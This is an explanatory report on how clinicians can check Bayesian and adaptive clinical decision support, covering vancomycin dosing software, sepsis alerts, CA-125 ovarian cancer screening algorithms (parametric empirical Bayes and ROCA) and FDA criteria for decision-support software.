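# Whether clinicians can verify probabilistic and adaptive clinical decision support

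## What these systems calculate and what it means to check them

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Some CDS only matches an order against a list, as when a prescription sets off an allergy warning. Other CDS combines a patient's measurements with statistics from many other patients to calculate a risk or a dose, and often compares the result with a cutoff. Hospitals use such programs to dose antibiotics, screen for cancer and warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Clinicians remain answerable for how they use the output, so it matters whether and how they can check it.

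Vancomycin is an antibiotic for resistant staphylococcal infections. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much can injure the kidneys. American guidelines from 2020 therefore set a target of 400 to 600 mg·h/L for a patient's total exposure over a day, measured as the area under the curve of drug concentration against time (AUC). At a community hospital in Missoula, Montana, pharmacists used a commercial program, InsightRX, to choose doses for patients with a body mass index of 40 or more. A typical regimen was about 2,400 mg a day, usually in two doses, with a predicted AUC of about 520 mg·h/L. What would a pharmacist or physician need in order to check that prediction?

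The last step of the calculation is to divide the daily dose by clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. This gives the AUC once the dose and the drug level have settled. With a clearance of 4.6 litres an hour, 2,400 mg a day gives an AUC of about 520. The program has to estimate clearance because the laboratory does not measure it. It starts from a population model, which gives the typical clearance for someone of this weight, age and kidney function, and how much patients vary around it. This starting estimate, which comes from data on other people, is the population prior. The program then searches for the values that best reconcile the prior with the one or two blood levels the laboratory has measured. The result is the posterior, the estimate updated with the patient's own data.

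The program's estimate therefore depends on which group of other people it starts from. *Impact of Sampling Strategy and Population Model on Bayesian Estimates of Vancomycin* (Ekkelboom, Hobart and colleagues, 2025) compared two population models on 44 courses of treatment at the Missoula hospital, using the same patients and the same pairs of blood levels for both. The two estimates of exposure were within 20% of each other in only 59% of cases, and they differed by 74% in the most extreme case.

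The comparison cannot show which estimate was right because nobody measured true exposure directly, and software updates over the four years may have added to the gap. There is reason to distrust the older model, Carreno. Hughes, Faldasz and colleagues (2026), who work for the maker of InsightRX, left it out of the algorithm they describe in *Development and Evaluation of a Vancomycin Pharmacokinetic Model Selection Algorithm* because small changes in sample timing or patient characteristics could shift its estimates substantially. A pharmacist could hardly have discovered this sensitivity from one patient's result in 2022.

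### A fixed rule and a calculated risk

An allergy warning is much easier to check. The chart lists a penicillin allergy, a physician orders amoxicillin, and a warning appears. The physician can check the reasoning from memory, because it depends only on whether amoxicillin is a penicillin and whether the patient has reacted to one. Hughes and Jackups (2022), in *Clinical Decision Support for Laboratory Testing*, note that most CDS still runs on explicit rules like this one, written by human experts. They contrast it with software that extracts patterns from large sets of patient records.

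The current version of the sepsis model from Epic, a large American vendor of electronic health records, runs 66 features of a patient's record through a large set of decision trees and produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. No clinician is going to repeat that calculation at the bedside. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024), a review of 130 systems, limits the term "clinical decision support" (CDS) to calculations that a human could not reasonably do by hand. Under that definition, clinicians would have to check a system's output by some means other than redoing the calculation.

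### Bayes' rule in whole numbers

Bayes' rule combines a prior with new evidence, and methods that use it, including the vancomycin program's, are called Bayesian. The rule is easiest to follow with counts of people.

Suppose a screening program runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 2%, or 20, have the disease. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, is 80%, so it flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves alone, is 90%, so it wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. That makes 114 alerts, of which 16 are right: about 14%. As a formula:

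probability of disease after an alert = (sensitivity × prior) ÷ [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)]

A quicker way to calculate the probability of disease after an alert is to multiply the prior odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8. Odds of 20 to 980 become 160 to 980, which is again a probability of 14%.

Now keep the program exactly as it is and move it to patients with a different prior.

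| Patients with the disease, per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |

An alert that is probably right on one ward may be more likely wrong than right on a ward where the disease is rarer. To judge whether an alert is probably right, a clinician needs to know how common the disease is among the patients the program runs on, as well as the program's sensitivity and specificity.

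Repeated measurements complicate this further. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also came back positive, the 14% would serve as the new prior, and multiplying the odds by 8 again would bring the probability to about 57%. But two sepsis scores taken 15 minutes apart are far from independent because they share nearly all their inputs, so treating them as separate evidence would count the same fever twice. A program that works with longitudinal data, meaning repeated measurements of the same patient over time, needs a model of how those measurements depend on one another, and a clinician would have to examine that model too or take it on trust.

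The invented figures are close to real ones. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran Epic's current model silently on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. At the cutoff the vendor recommended for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62%, specificity was 87.6%, and 14.5% of flagged stays involved sepsis. These figures count each stay once, however often the score crossed the cutoff. When the researchers instead judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4% of positive predictions were correct. The 4% figure is closer to the chance that an alert is correct when a nurse sees it.

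A model's error rates can vary between hospitals, as the prior does. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Epic product in four American health systems, where sepsis rates ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. With cutoffs set to catch 60% of cases in each system, the share of flagged stays that involved sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%. The University of Michigan had the second-highest sepsis rate but the lowest share of correct alerts, because the model's specificity there was 83%, compared with 96% at the system with the least sepsis. The table above holds the error rates constant to isolate the effect of the prior, but a hospital has to measure both the error rates and the prior on its own patients.

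### What "adaptive" can mean

People call several quite different arrangements adaptive, and each leaves the clinician with a different problem.

A personal threshold is a cutoff that a fixed rule automatically recalculates for each patient as results accumulate. One ovarian-cancer screening algorithm, for example, compares each new level of the blood marker CA-125 with the woman's own earlier levels. Two women with the same result today can therefore get different advice. A clinician can follow changes in the cutoff if the report shows the earlier results and the current cutoff, but not if it shows only "normal" or "elevated".

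A reset threshold is a cutoff that people change for a whole group of patients. *Impact of revised criteria set on electronic early-warning infection alerts* (Michaels, Stanaj and colleagues) describes a New York hospital system that replaced the ordinary adult criteria for sepsis alerts during delivery visits with a heart-rate cutoff of 120 beats a minute. Stanford Hospital chose a cutoff of 65 for its deterioration score after a local validation study, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024). The institution makes these decisions, and they change which patients trigger alerts without changing any patient's score. A clinician who never looks at the score may therefore notice only that a shift has more or fewer alerts. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) points out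 that rules silencing repeat alerts also change no prediction, and that a hospital should not present the resulting drop in alerts as an improvement in the model.

About half of the systems in the review by Gray and colleagues sorted patients into classes, such as low and high risk, but only 35 papers explained the sorting rule. In 17 of those papers, the cutoff was arbitrary.

Refitting a model means re-estimating its internal parameters from newer data. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues refitted Epic's model to their own past patients before they switched it on. After a refit, identical vital signs and laboratory values can produce a different score. The developer or the hospital's data team makes the change, and the screen may look the same as before. Replacing one model with another has the same effect. The Missoula hospital moved to a new population model for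 vancomycin in July 2023, and InsightRX no longer offers the old one, so a pharmacist cannot run both to see why similar patients now get different estimates.

Writers on regulation mostly have this last kind of change in mind. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (2026) applies "adaptive" to systems whose behaviour may change after deployment through ongoing learning, recalibration or scheduled updates. According to *AEGIS* (2026), manufacturers generally lock AI devices once regulators have authorised them, and any later modification requires controlled validation, so systems that rewrite themselves continuously are rarer than the word "adaptive" suggests. *Regulatory Frameworks for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software in China* (2024) defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result for the same input. A program with a personal threshold can meet that definition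 because it gives the same answer each time the same full patient history is entered, even though the cutoff moves at every visit. In principle, an outsider can therefore reproduce its result years later, but can do the same for a refitted model only if someone has kept the old version.

### What there is to check

Checking a recommendation can mean checking its input data, how the output was derived, whether it suits the individual patient, or how well the system has performed over many patients. All four checks apply to the vancomycin dose, and they require very different resources.

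Clinicians are better placed to check the input data than any other part of the system. The estimate depends on the patient's weight, kidney function, dose times and blood draw times. In Missoula, the morning draw was at about 5 a.m., between doses at 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., so many levels were measured in the middle of the dosing interval. The program can handle this if the recorded times are correct. A nurse may know that the evening dose was given two hours late, which the program cannot work out from its other data.

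Checking the derivation means establishing that the output follows from the inputs. For vancomycin, this requires the population model's equations, the weight the program gives to each measurement, and a second piece of software to repeat the calculation. A competing product is not quite adequate. Alnezary, Almutairi and colleagues (2023), in *The Significance of Bayesian Pharmacokinetics in Dosing for Critically Ill Patients*, warn that different Bayesian programs can recommend substantially different doses for the same patient, so a mismatch may reflect a different prior rather than an error in either program.

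How much a clinician can check also depends on their role. *Model-informed AUC-guided dosing for parenteral vancomycin in critically ill patients* (Gundlach, Kunkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at the University Hospital of Würzburg. A trained pharmacist ran the program, gave recent blood levels more weight when a patient's condition was changing, and could examine much of the derivation. The pharmacist then gave the physician the recommended dose by telephone or in writing.

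A correctly derived result can still suit the patient badly. InsightRX grades how well its model matches the measured blood levels as good, intermediate or poor. Ekkelboom and colleagues found that this grade depends heavily on how much data the program has. When it had two levels, 23% of fits were intermediate or poor, compared with at most 5% when it had one. They describe a 41-year-old man weighing 191 kg whose fit was good when the program used only the lower of his two levels. Adding the other level, which was unexpectedly high, raised his estimated exposure by 48% and made the fit poor. His creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had doubled from its baseline, so a clinician reading the chart had reason to be suspicious even though the single-level fit was graded good.

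A clinician cannot check the system's track record at the bedside, because doing so requires many patients with known outcomes. *Model-Informed Precision Dosing of Vancomycin in Hospitalized Children* (2020) describes how one children's hospital tested a population model for vancomycin against 190 past blood levels from 86 of its own patients.

In this report, verification means checking whether a single recommendation uses correct inputs, is soundly derived and fits the patient. Validation means testing a system's performance over many patients. Neither replaces the other. A well-validated program will still recommend a bad dose if someone enters the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. An estimate can also be derived without error and still be poor because the population model behind it is poor.

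Validation includes checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a program is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients given a 10% risk will have the event. A single patient's outcome cannot confirm or refute a 10% risk, because either outcome is compatible with it. Some scores are not probabilities. Epic's sepsis score, for example, ranks patients, and a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis.

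Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily or to miss what it did not flag, can also keep clinicians from catching errors. The FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, separates errors of commission, such as giving a wrong dose because the program recommended it, from errors of omission. In the 1,000-patient example, the errors of omission would involve the 4 sick patients who set off no alert. The bias grows when a situation is urgent and there is too little time to consider other information, according to the agency's 2026 guidance on CDS, and most sepsis alerts appear under those conditions.

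There are three main views on who should check what. The first is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of every recommendation they act on, an idea also found in legal tests in the United States and Europe. The second is that patients are safer with a system that has performed well in rigorous testing, whether or not anyone can explain its individual outputs. The third is that oversight should be the job of hospitals, regulators and specialist teams with the data and time to do it, rather than individual clinicians.

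This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts. Can clinicians reason from a base rate to a posterior probability well enough to notice when a stated risk is wrong? Do explanations help them catch wrong outputs, or mainly make them more confident in any output, right or wrong? How long does a validation result hold after someone refits the model or changes the cutoff? When a clinician reviews the software's advice, are the final decisions better than either would have reached alone?

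## How patient history and population data set a personal threshold

CA-125 is a protein that many ovarian cancers release into the blood, and doctors usually treat anything up to 35 units per millilitre (U/mL) as normal. Suppose a woman's last three annual results averaged 7 U/mL and this year's result is 15. That is normal by the fixed cutoff, but a screening rule with a personal threshold could flag her. Her doctor might reasonably ask why she should have another test when her result is less than half the cutoff. For one such rule, the doctor can work out the answer with a calculator and four numbers from the laboratory.

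### Working out one woman's limit

The rule is called parametric empirical Bayes. It is "parametric" because it assumes that results follow a bell curve, and "empirical" because its prior comes from measurements of real people. McIntosh and Urban (2003), in *A parametric empirical Bayes method for cancer screening using longitudinal observations*, designed it with new markers in mind. Earlier methods needed a model of how a marker behaves from the start of a disease until diagnosis, and the data for that can take years to collect. Parametric empirical Bayes needs only a model of people without the disease, and it flags results that fit that model badly.

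Tayob, Richardson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating screening approaches for hepatocellular carcinoma*, describe a two-layer model. Each healthy person has a usual level of the marker, and the between-person variance measures how widely these levels spread around the population mean. The within-person variance measures how widely a person's results spread around their own usual level. For CA-125, the calculation uses the logarithm of each result because the logarithms follow a bell curve much more closely than the raw values do, according to Blyuss, Burnell and colleagues in *Comparison of longitudinal CA125 algorithms as a first line screen*.

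This example uses invented but plausible values: a population mean of 2.3 in natural logarithms (about 10 U/mL), a between-person variance of 0.16 and a within-person variance of 0.04. The doctor also needs z, which sets how many false alarms the programme will accept. With z = 2.326, 1% of healthy women exceed their limit at each test.

At a woman's first test the laboratory knows nothing about her usual level, so both kinds of variation count in full:

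limit = 2.3 + 2.326 × √(0.16 + 0.04) = 3.34, or about 28 U/mL

Once she has n earlier results, the rule predicts her next one by combining her own average with the population mean. The weight on her own average is

B = between-person variance ÷ (between-person variance + within-person variance ÷ n)

Dividing the within-person variance by n reflects the fact that an average of several results is steadier than any one of them. With three results, B = 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.0133) = 0.92. Her three results average 7, or 1.95 on the log scale, so the prediction is

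predicted mean = 2.3 + 0.92 × (1.95 − 2.3) = 1.97, or about 7.2 U/mL

The prediction has two sources of error. Her next result will scatter around her usual level, and three results do not pin that level down exactly. Together they give

predictive variance = 0.04 + 0.16 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.052

The square root is 0.229, the predictive standard deviation, and the new limit follows:

limit = 1.97 + 2.326 × 0.229 = 2.51, or about 12 U/mL

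Her result of 15 is over the limit. It is 3.2 standard deviations above the prediction, and under the model only about 1 in 1,500 healthy women with her history would have a result that high. As a first result, 15 would have meant very little, because about 18 in 100 healthy women would have a result at least that high.

### When the population matters

If the laboratory had taken its population mean from a different group of women, whose typical level was about 13 U/mL instead of 10, the mean on the log scale would be 2.6 instead of 2.3. The table shows the limit for a woman whose earlier results average 7 U/mL.

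| Earlier results | Weight on her own average | Limit, population mean 2.3 | Limit, population mean 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28.2 | 38.1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 14.0 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 11.5 | 11.6 |

The choice of population changes the first limit by 35% but the limit after three results by only about 2%. A clinician with a flagged first result should therefore ask where the population mean came from and whether the patient resembles those people. The answers hardly matter by the third or fourth test. Similarly, the vancomycin program's population model matters most when few blood levels have been measured.

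That reassurance applies only to the population mean. The within-person variance also comes from other people, and its influence doesn't fade as her results accumulate. If the laboratory had used 0.09 instead of 0.04, it would have assumed that a healthy woman's results typically vary by about 30% from test to test rather than 20%. Her limit after three results would then be about 16, and the rule would not flag her result of 15. Even with a very long history, her limit would settle at twice her usual level instead of 1.6 times. A patient's own chart can't show which variance is right for her until it contains many results.

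Each programme has to choose a value of z, because the data do not determine a correct one. A programme willing to flag one healthy woman in ten at each test would use 1.282, which would give a limit of about 9.6 for the same history. At the stricter 1% setting, about one healthy woman in ten would still get at least one false alarm over ten annual tests.

Personal limits can also go up. A woman whose three results average 30 gets a limit of about 47, so a later result of 38 would not raise an alarm, although it exceeds the usual cutoff. This spares people with naturally high levels from repeated false alarms. Tayob and colleagues tested the rule on alpha-fetoprotein, a liver-cancer marker, in American veterans with cirrhosis. They set every method to raise false alarms on 10% of tests. With a fixed cutoff, 4.15% of patients had more than two false alarms, compared with 1.79% under parametric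 empirical Bayes. Parametric empirical Bayes also detected 64% of cancers, compared with 54% for the fixed cutoff. The researchers still counted any result of 400 ng/mL or more as positive, whatever the patient's history.

The formula uses the plain average of the earlier results, ignoring their order, so it cannot distinguish a steady climb from random scatter. With the illustrative values above, a woman could have annual results of 7, 10, 13 and 16 without ever crossing her limit, because each result raises the next limit. A clinician looking at those results in order would notice that her marker had more than doubled, whatever the software reported. Cancer would often cause a sharper jump than this between annual tests.

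### ROCA and the two stories it compares

A flag from parametric empirical Bayes means that a result is unusual for a healthy woman with that history. It does not give the probability that she has cancer. The Risk of Ovarian Cancer Algorithm (ROCA) does, but it needs much more information.

Skates, Pauler and Jacobs (2001), in *Screening based on the risk of cancer calculation*, derived the probability of disease from a person's whole series of marker levels. ROCA has two models of a woman's results. In the healthy model, her CA-125 varies around a level of her own, much as in parametric empirical Bayes. In the cancer model, it does the same until a tumour begins, then rises exponentially as the tumour grows. The algorithm calculates how probable her results are under each model. It then multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these probabilities to get the odds of cancer, as in the 1,000-patient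 example. Menon, Griffin and Gentry-Maharaj (2014), in *Ovarian cancer screening*, explain that the prior is the incidence of ovarian cancer at the woman's age.

Nobody knows when a given woman's tumour would have started or how fast her marker would rise, so the cancer model has to average over many possible dates and slopes. This averaging is too complex for a pocket calculator. It also makes ROCA depend on how cancers behaved in other women, whereas parametric empirical Bayes depends only on data from healthy people.

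Parametric empirical Bayes sets a separate CA-125 limit for each woman, whereas ROCA estimates each woman's risk and compares it with cutoffs that are the same for everyone.

### The UK trial

The United Kingdom Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening recruited 202,638 postmenopausal women between 2001 and 2005. It assigned a quarter to annual CA-125 tests interpreted with ROCA, a quarter to annual ultrasound and half to no screening. *Risk Algorithm Using Serial Biomarker Measurements Doubles the Number of Screen-Detected Cancers* (Menon, Ryan and colleagues, 2015) reports on 46,237 women in the ROCA group who returned for annual tests after their first.

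Central software sorted the women by risk after every annual test. Those at normal risk waited for next year's test. Those at intermediate risk had another CA-125 test in 12 weeks, and those at elevated risk had another test and a transvaginal ultrasound in six weeks. If the calculated risk went above 1 in 5, the protocol recommended surgery whatever the scan showed.

The trial team originally set the cutoff between normal and intermediate risk at 1 in 1,818 and the cutoff between intermediate and elevated risk at 1 in 500, to put about 15% of women in the intermediate group and 2% in the elevated group. In April 2005, after reviewing the algorithm's performance, the team lowered the cutoffs to 1 in 3,500 and 1 in 1,000 to keep those proportions on target, which made this a reset threshold in the terms used earlier. A woman with a calculated risk of 1 in 2,500 would have been told to return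 in a year if she was assessed in March 2005, but in 12 weeks for a blood test if she was assessed in May. A doctor who recalculated her risk correctly could not have explained the different advice without knowing about the reset.

Over almost 300,000 annual screens, 155 women had an invasive ovarian or tubal cancer that was found by screening or diagnosed within a year of their last test. ROCA had classified 135 of them (87.1%) as above normal risk at the annual test. A fixed cutoff of 35 would have identified 64 (41.3%).

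This comparison overstates ROCA's advantage, because the cutoff of 35 would also have led to far fewer repeat tests (after 1.9% of screens, against 10.0% with ROCA). A fixed cutoff of about 21, which gives the same rate of false alarms as ROCA, catches 68.4% of cancers. Compared with that cutoff, using each woman's history raises detection by about 19 percentage points rather than 46, which is still a large gain.

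ROCA also spread repeat tests across more women than a fixed cutoff would have. A cutoff of 22 would have led to repeat tests after 9.7% of screens, almost the same share as ROCA, but for only 8,596 women, each recalled more than three times on average. ROCA led to repeat tests for 20,485 women, or 44% of the group, about 1.4 times each. A personal threshold keeps the same women from being recalled year after year, but many more women receive a worrying letter.

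Perhaps none of this gain requires ROCA's more complicated model. Blyuss and colleagues split the trial's data in half, estimated the values for parametric empirical Bayes from one half and tested the rule on the other. It caught 88.5% of cancers and gave a correct negative result on 89.5% of tests in women without cancer. ROCA's published figures were 87.1% and 87.6%. The researchers did not run ROCA on the same half of the data, and because the main test included only 104 cancers, the uncertainty in the share caught runs from about 81% to 93%. The comparison could therefore miss a modest difference in either direction. However, two of the researchers hold a patent on ROCA and had no obvious commercial reason to favor a competing method.

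Adding more markers did not help either. *Multi-Marker Longitudinal Algorithms Incorporating HE4 and CA125 in Ovarian Cancer Screening* (Gentry-Maharaj, Blyuss and colleagues, 2020) reports that adding up to three other blood markers to another CA-125 trend algorithm reduced detection from 90.5% to between 81% and 86.5% at the same false-alarm rate. For CA-125 at least, a one-line formula seems to lose little or no accuracy.

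*Longitudinal screening algorithm that incorporates change over time in CA125 levels* (Drescher, Shah and colleagues, 2013) compared parametric empirical Bayes with a fixed cutoff in an American study of 44 ovarian cancers. When parametric empirical Bayes flagged a cancer first, it did so about 10 months earlier, at a CA-125 of around 20 U/mL. A doctor acting on that signal would be responding to a level that laboratories report as normal.

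Most of these flags will still be false. In the UK trial, about 1 annual screen in 1,900 involved a woman whose cancer was diagnosed within the next year. At the detection and false-alarm rates that Blyuss and colleagues measured, only about 1 flag in 230 would be correct. That many false alarms would be indefensible if a flag led straight to an operation, but they are tolerable when it leads to a second blood test.

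### Two cancers that got away

Screening missed 22 of the 155 cancers. In 20 of those cases, ROCA had classed the woman as normal at her annual test, so clinicians had no alert to question.

One woman had no symptoms, a CA-125 of 29 and a calculated risk of 1 in 4. The protocol recommended surgery, but her pelvic MRI was normal and the clinical team returned her to annual screening. Eight months later she had symptoms, and doctors diagnosed stage III high-grade serous carcinoma, the most common and most lethal type of ovarian cancer.

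Her CA-125 was under 35 and her scan showed nothing, so the case for operating rested entirely on a calculation. To raise her risk from the trial's average of 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 4, her series of results had to be about 640 times as probable under the cancer model as under the healthy one. That ratio came from the change since her earlier results, so a clinician who looked mainly at the latest result of 29 would have missed most of the evidence.

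Surgeons also had reason to be cautious. The 2014 review by Menon and colleagues describes 147 women in the trial whose calculated risk was at least 1 in 5 despite two normal or unsatisfactory ultrasound scans, and 15 of them had cancer. A surgeon who refused to operate on any of the 147 would have been right about 132 women but would have left 15 cancers in place. In the early years of the trial, surgeons were reluctant to operate when imaging showed nothing, which delayed some operations. Across the whole programme, surgeons operated on 640 women and found 133 invasive cancers. Of the 441 women who had normal or benign tissue, 20 had complications.

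The team needed to know how much a normal scan should lower a risk of 1 in 4. In the 2015 trial report, among 70 women whose cancers were found by screening while their CA-125 was still in the normal range, 29 (41%) had nothing abnormal on their first ultrasound scan. On the assumption most favourable to the scan, that every healthy woman has a normal one, a normal result multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.41. Odds of 1 to 3 become about 1 to 7, so the risk falls no lower than about 1 in 8. MRI may be better than ultrasound at finding small tumours, so the calculation does not apply exactly to this patient. But it uses only a published count and Bayes' rule, and a clinician could do it in a minute without access to the algorithm.

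ROCA classed the other woman as intermediate at her annual test and at the first repeat, then as normal at the second repeat, so she returned to annual screening. Eleven months later she had a stage IV high-grade serous cancer. Nobody had overridden ROCA's classifications. A calculation that updates with each new result can lower a risk as well as raise it, and a marker that stops rising looks more like ordinary variation than a growing tumour. A doctor who redid the calculation would probably have found no mistake, since none was reported. Only a different rule could have protected her, such as one requiring a scan after two intermediate results in a row, and estimating how many extra scans that rule would cause would take data on thousands of women.

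The 87.1% figure counts both women as successes because it measures only whether ROCA raised a concern at the annual test, not what happened next. Screening as a whole, with its repeat tests, scans and clinical decisions, found 133 of the 155 cancers, or 85.8%. The share drops to 74.4% when cancers diagnosed up to two years after the last test are included.

### Finding cancers and preventing deaths

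For several years the trial looked successful but unconfirmed. Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues then reported deaths after a median follow-up of 16.3 years in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (2021). Ovarian or tubal cancer had killed 296 of the 50,625 women in the ROCA group (0.58%) and 619 of the 101,314 women in the unscreened group (0.61%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). Ultrasound screening had not significantly reduced deaths either.

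Screening had led doctors to find some cancers earlier. Compared with the unscreened group, the ROCA group had 47% more stage I cancers and 25% fewer stage IV cancers. Stage III and IV cancers together were only about 10% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers think that many of the cancers screening caught earlier had a poor outlook from the start, and that starting the treatments then available sooner did not change it.

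In a more recent analysis, *Can ovarian cancer screening work?*, Lange, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used the trial's individual records to model how high-grade serous cancers progress. They estimated that such a cancer is detectable at an early stage for only 0.29 years on average, or about 15 weeks. An annual test will usually miss that window, however good the algorithm is. After a positive annual test, women whose cancers were found by screening waited a median of 20 weeks for surgery, and those with CA-125 in the normal range waited 30. Detecting cancer in this second group depended on the personal threshold, and they waited longest because repeat tests had to confirm their risk.

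The model assumes that every tumour passes through a detectable early stage, which may not be true, so the opportunity for early detection could be smaller. In simulations, continuing to screen until 2020 would have cut deaths by 15% at most. A 20% reduction would have needed tests that could detect early disease for a full year before it spread, and catch at least 70% of cases in that time.

This makes a recommendation hard for a clinician to judge. A ROCA alert could rest on correct arithmetic and an accurate risk estimate, and the woman could have cancer, yet acting on the alert might still not lengthen her life. Only a randomised trial could settle that, and the ROCA trial took two decades. The US Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend screening women at average risk, as *Screening, Risk Reduction Strategies, and Clinical Management of Unaffected Carriers* notes. In England,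 primary care clinicians reserve CA-125 tests for people with possible symptoms, according to *CA125 and age-based models for ovarian cancer detection in primary care*.

### Who could recompute what

The two methods leave a clinician in quite different positions, even though they use the same blood test and perform about equally well.

| Step | Parametric empirical Bayes | ROCA |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the earlier results are complete, belong to the patient and come from the same laboratory method | From the chart | From the chart |
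| Turn those results into a limit or a risk | Calculator, if the laboratory gives the population mean, the two variances and z | ROCA software |
| Compare the output with the cutoff | By eye | By eye, if the report gives the current cutoffs |
| Re-estimate the population values | Repeated results from many healthy women | Repeated results from healthy women and from women who developed cancer, plus incidence by age |
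| Test how many cancers the method catches and how many false alarms it raises | Results and outcomes for thousands of women | Results and outcomes for thousands of women |

A laboratory could estimate the values for parametric empirical Bayes from its own records. Blyuss and colleagues estimated the within-person variance as half the variance of the difference between women's first and second results, then subtracted it from the total variance to get the between-person variance. This requires many paired tests from healthy women, but no cancer cases and no help from a developer. A hospital that did this could print all four numbers beside each result, but would have to update them if it re-estimated the model.

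ROCA offers no such route. Abcodia, a company, holds the licence, and re-estimating the cancer model requires years of blood results from women who later developed cancer. The trial team shares its data, without names, with researchers who submit a sound proposal, obtain ethical approval and sign an access agreement, but a doctor won't go through that process while a flagged patient is waiting.

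## The case for letting clinicians review every recommendation

After a normal scan, a surgeon could revise a ROCA risk of 1 in 4 to about 1 in 8 without access to the algorithm, but would need to know which inputs it uses. The revision is sound only because ROCA uses a woman's age and CA-125 results, not her scans. If the algorithm had already included the scan, the revision would count it twice, and 1 in 4 would be the better figure.

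The argument for letting clinicians review every recommendation is that they answer for the patient and often know things the software doesn't, such as that the evening dose was given two hours late or that the fever began during a blood transfusion. Suppose a program puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 10%, a nurse notices that he has become confused, and confusion is four times as common in patients like him who have sepsis as in those who don't (an invented figure). If the program doesn't use confusion as an input, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the risk is about 31%. If it does, the risk is still 10%. The nurse can't tell which is right without at least a list of the program's inputs.

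A list does not always give clinicians enough information. The vancomycin program rated its fit as good for the 191 kg man in Missoula, but that rating did not show how heavily the estimate relied on one blood level and the population prior. A pharmacist who knew this would have had good reason to order another level.

Clinicians are also responsible for the treatment they propose. A woman with a CA-125 of 29 and a normal scan may ask why her surgeon wants to operate, and "the software recommended it" is a poor answer. To give a better one, the surgeon needs to see that her CA-125 results have risen and how much weight the calculation gives to that rise.

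The case for review assumes that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation will use it well. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have partly relied on that assumption, though neither group has required a review of every recommendation.

### What American law exempts

Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016. Among other things, it took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of the FDA's device rules. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in which the agency interprets this part of the law, sets out four criteria. To be exempt, software has to meet all of them:

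1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
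4. Its purpose is to enable that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when making a decision about an individual patient.

A program that fails a criterion can still be sold legally, but it remains a device under FDA oversight, and the agency may have to review it before it reaches the market. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to reveal the basis of a recommendation, because those who do may avoid device regulation, but it gives clinicians no general right to see that basis.

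The fourth criterion also concerns what the developer intends, and it doesn't require developers to prove that clinicians catch errors. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion.

The agency has revised its interpretation twice this year. A version of January 6 replaced the 2022 guidance, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes, and the current version followed on January 29. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers:

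- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- list the inputs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them and what quality they need;
- describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
- show relevant facts about the individual patient with each recommendation, and point out any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

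The description of the data should let a clinician judge whether the people in it resemble her own patients, and the study results should show any groups in which the algorithm was untested or performed inconsistently. The FDA wants developers to provide this information even for complex or proprietary software. It also warns against information overload and asks developers to put the facts most relevant to the decision first. These recommendations are not binding, and a developer can choose another approach that satisfies the statute.

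A pharmacist with all this information could check the inputs to a vancomycin estimate and judge whether the population model suits the patient, but she couldn't repeat the calculation. The FDA says clinicians benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient, but a developer could follow every recommendation on the agency's list without publishing an equation. Being able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation is a weaker standard than being able to check its derivation.

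### When there is no time to review

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, however much the developer discloses, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. For example, a program might predict future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood marker of heart strain. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on it, provided that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. But if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA considers it a device and intends to oversee it.

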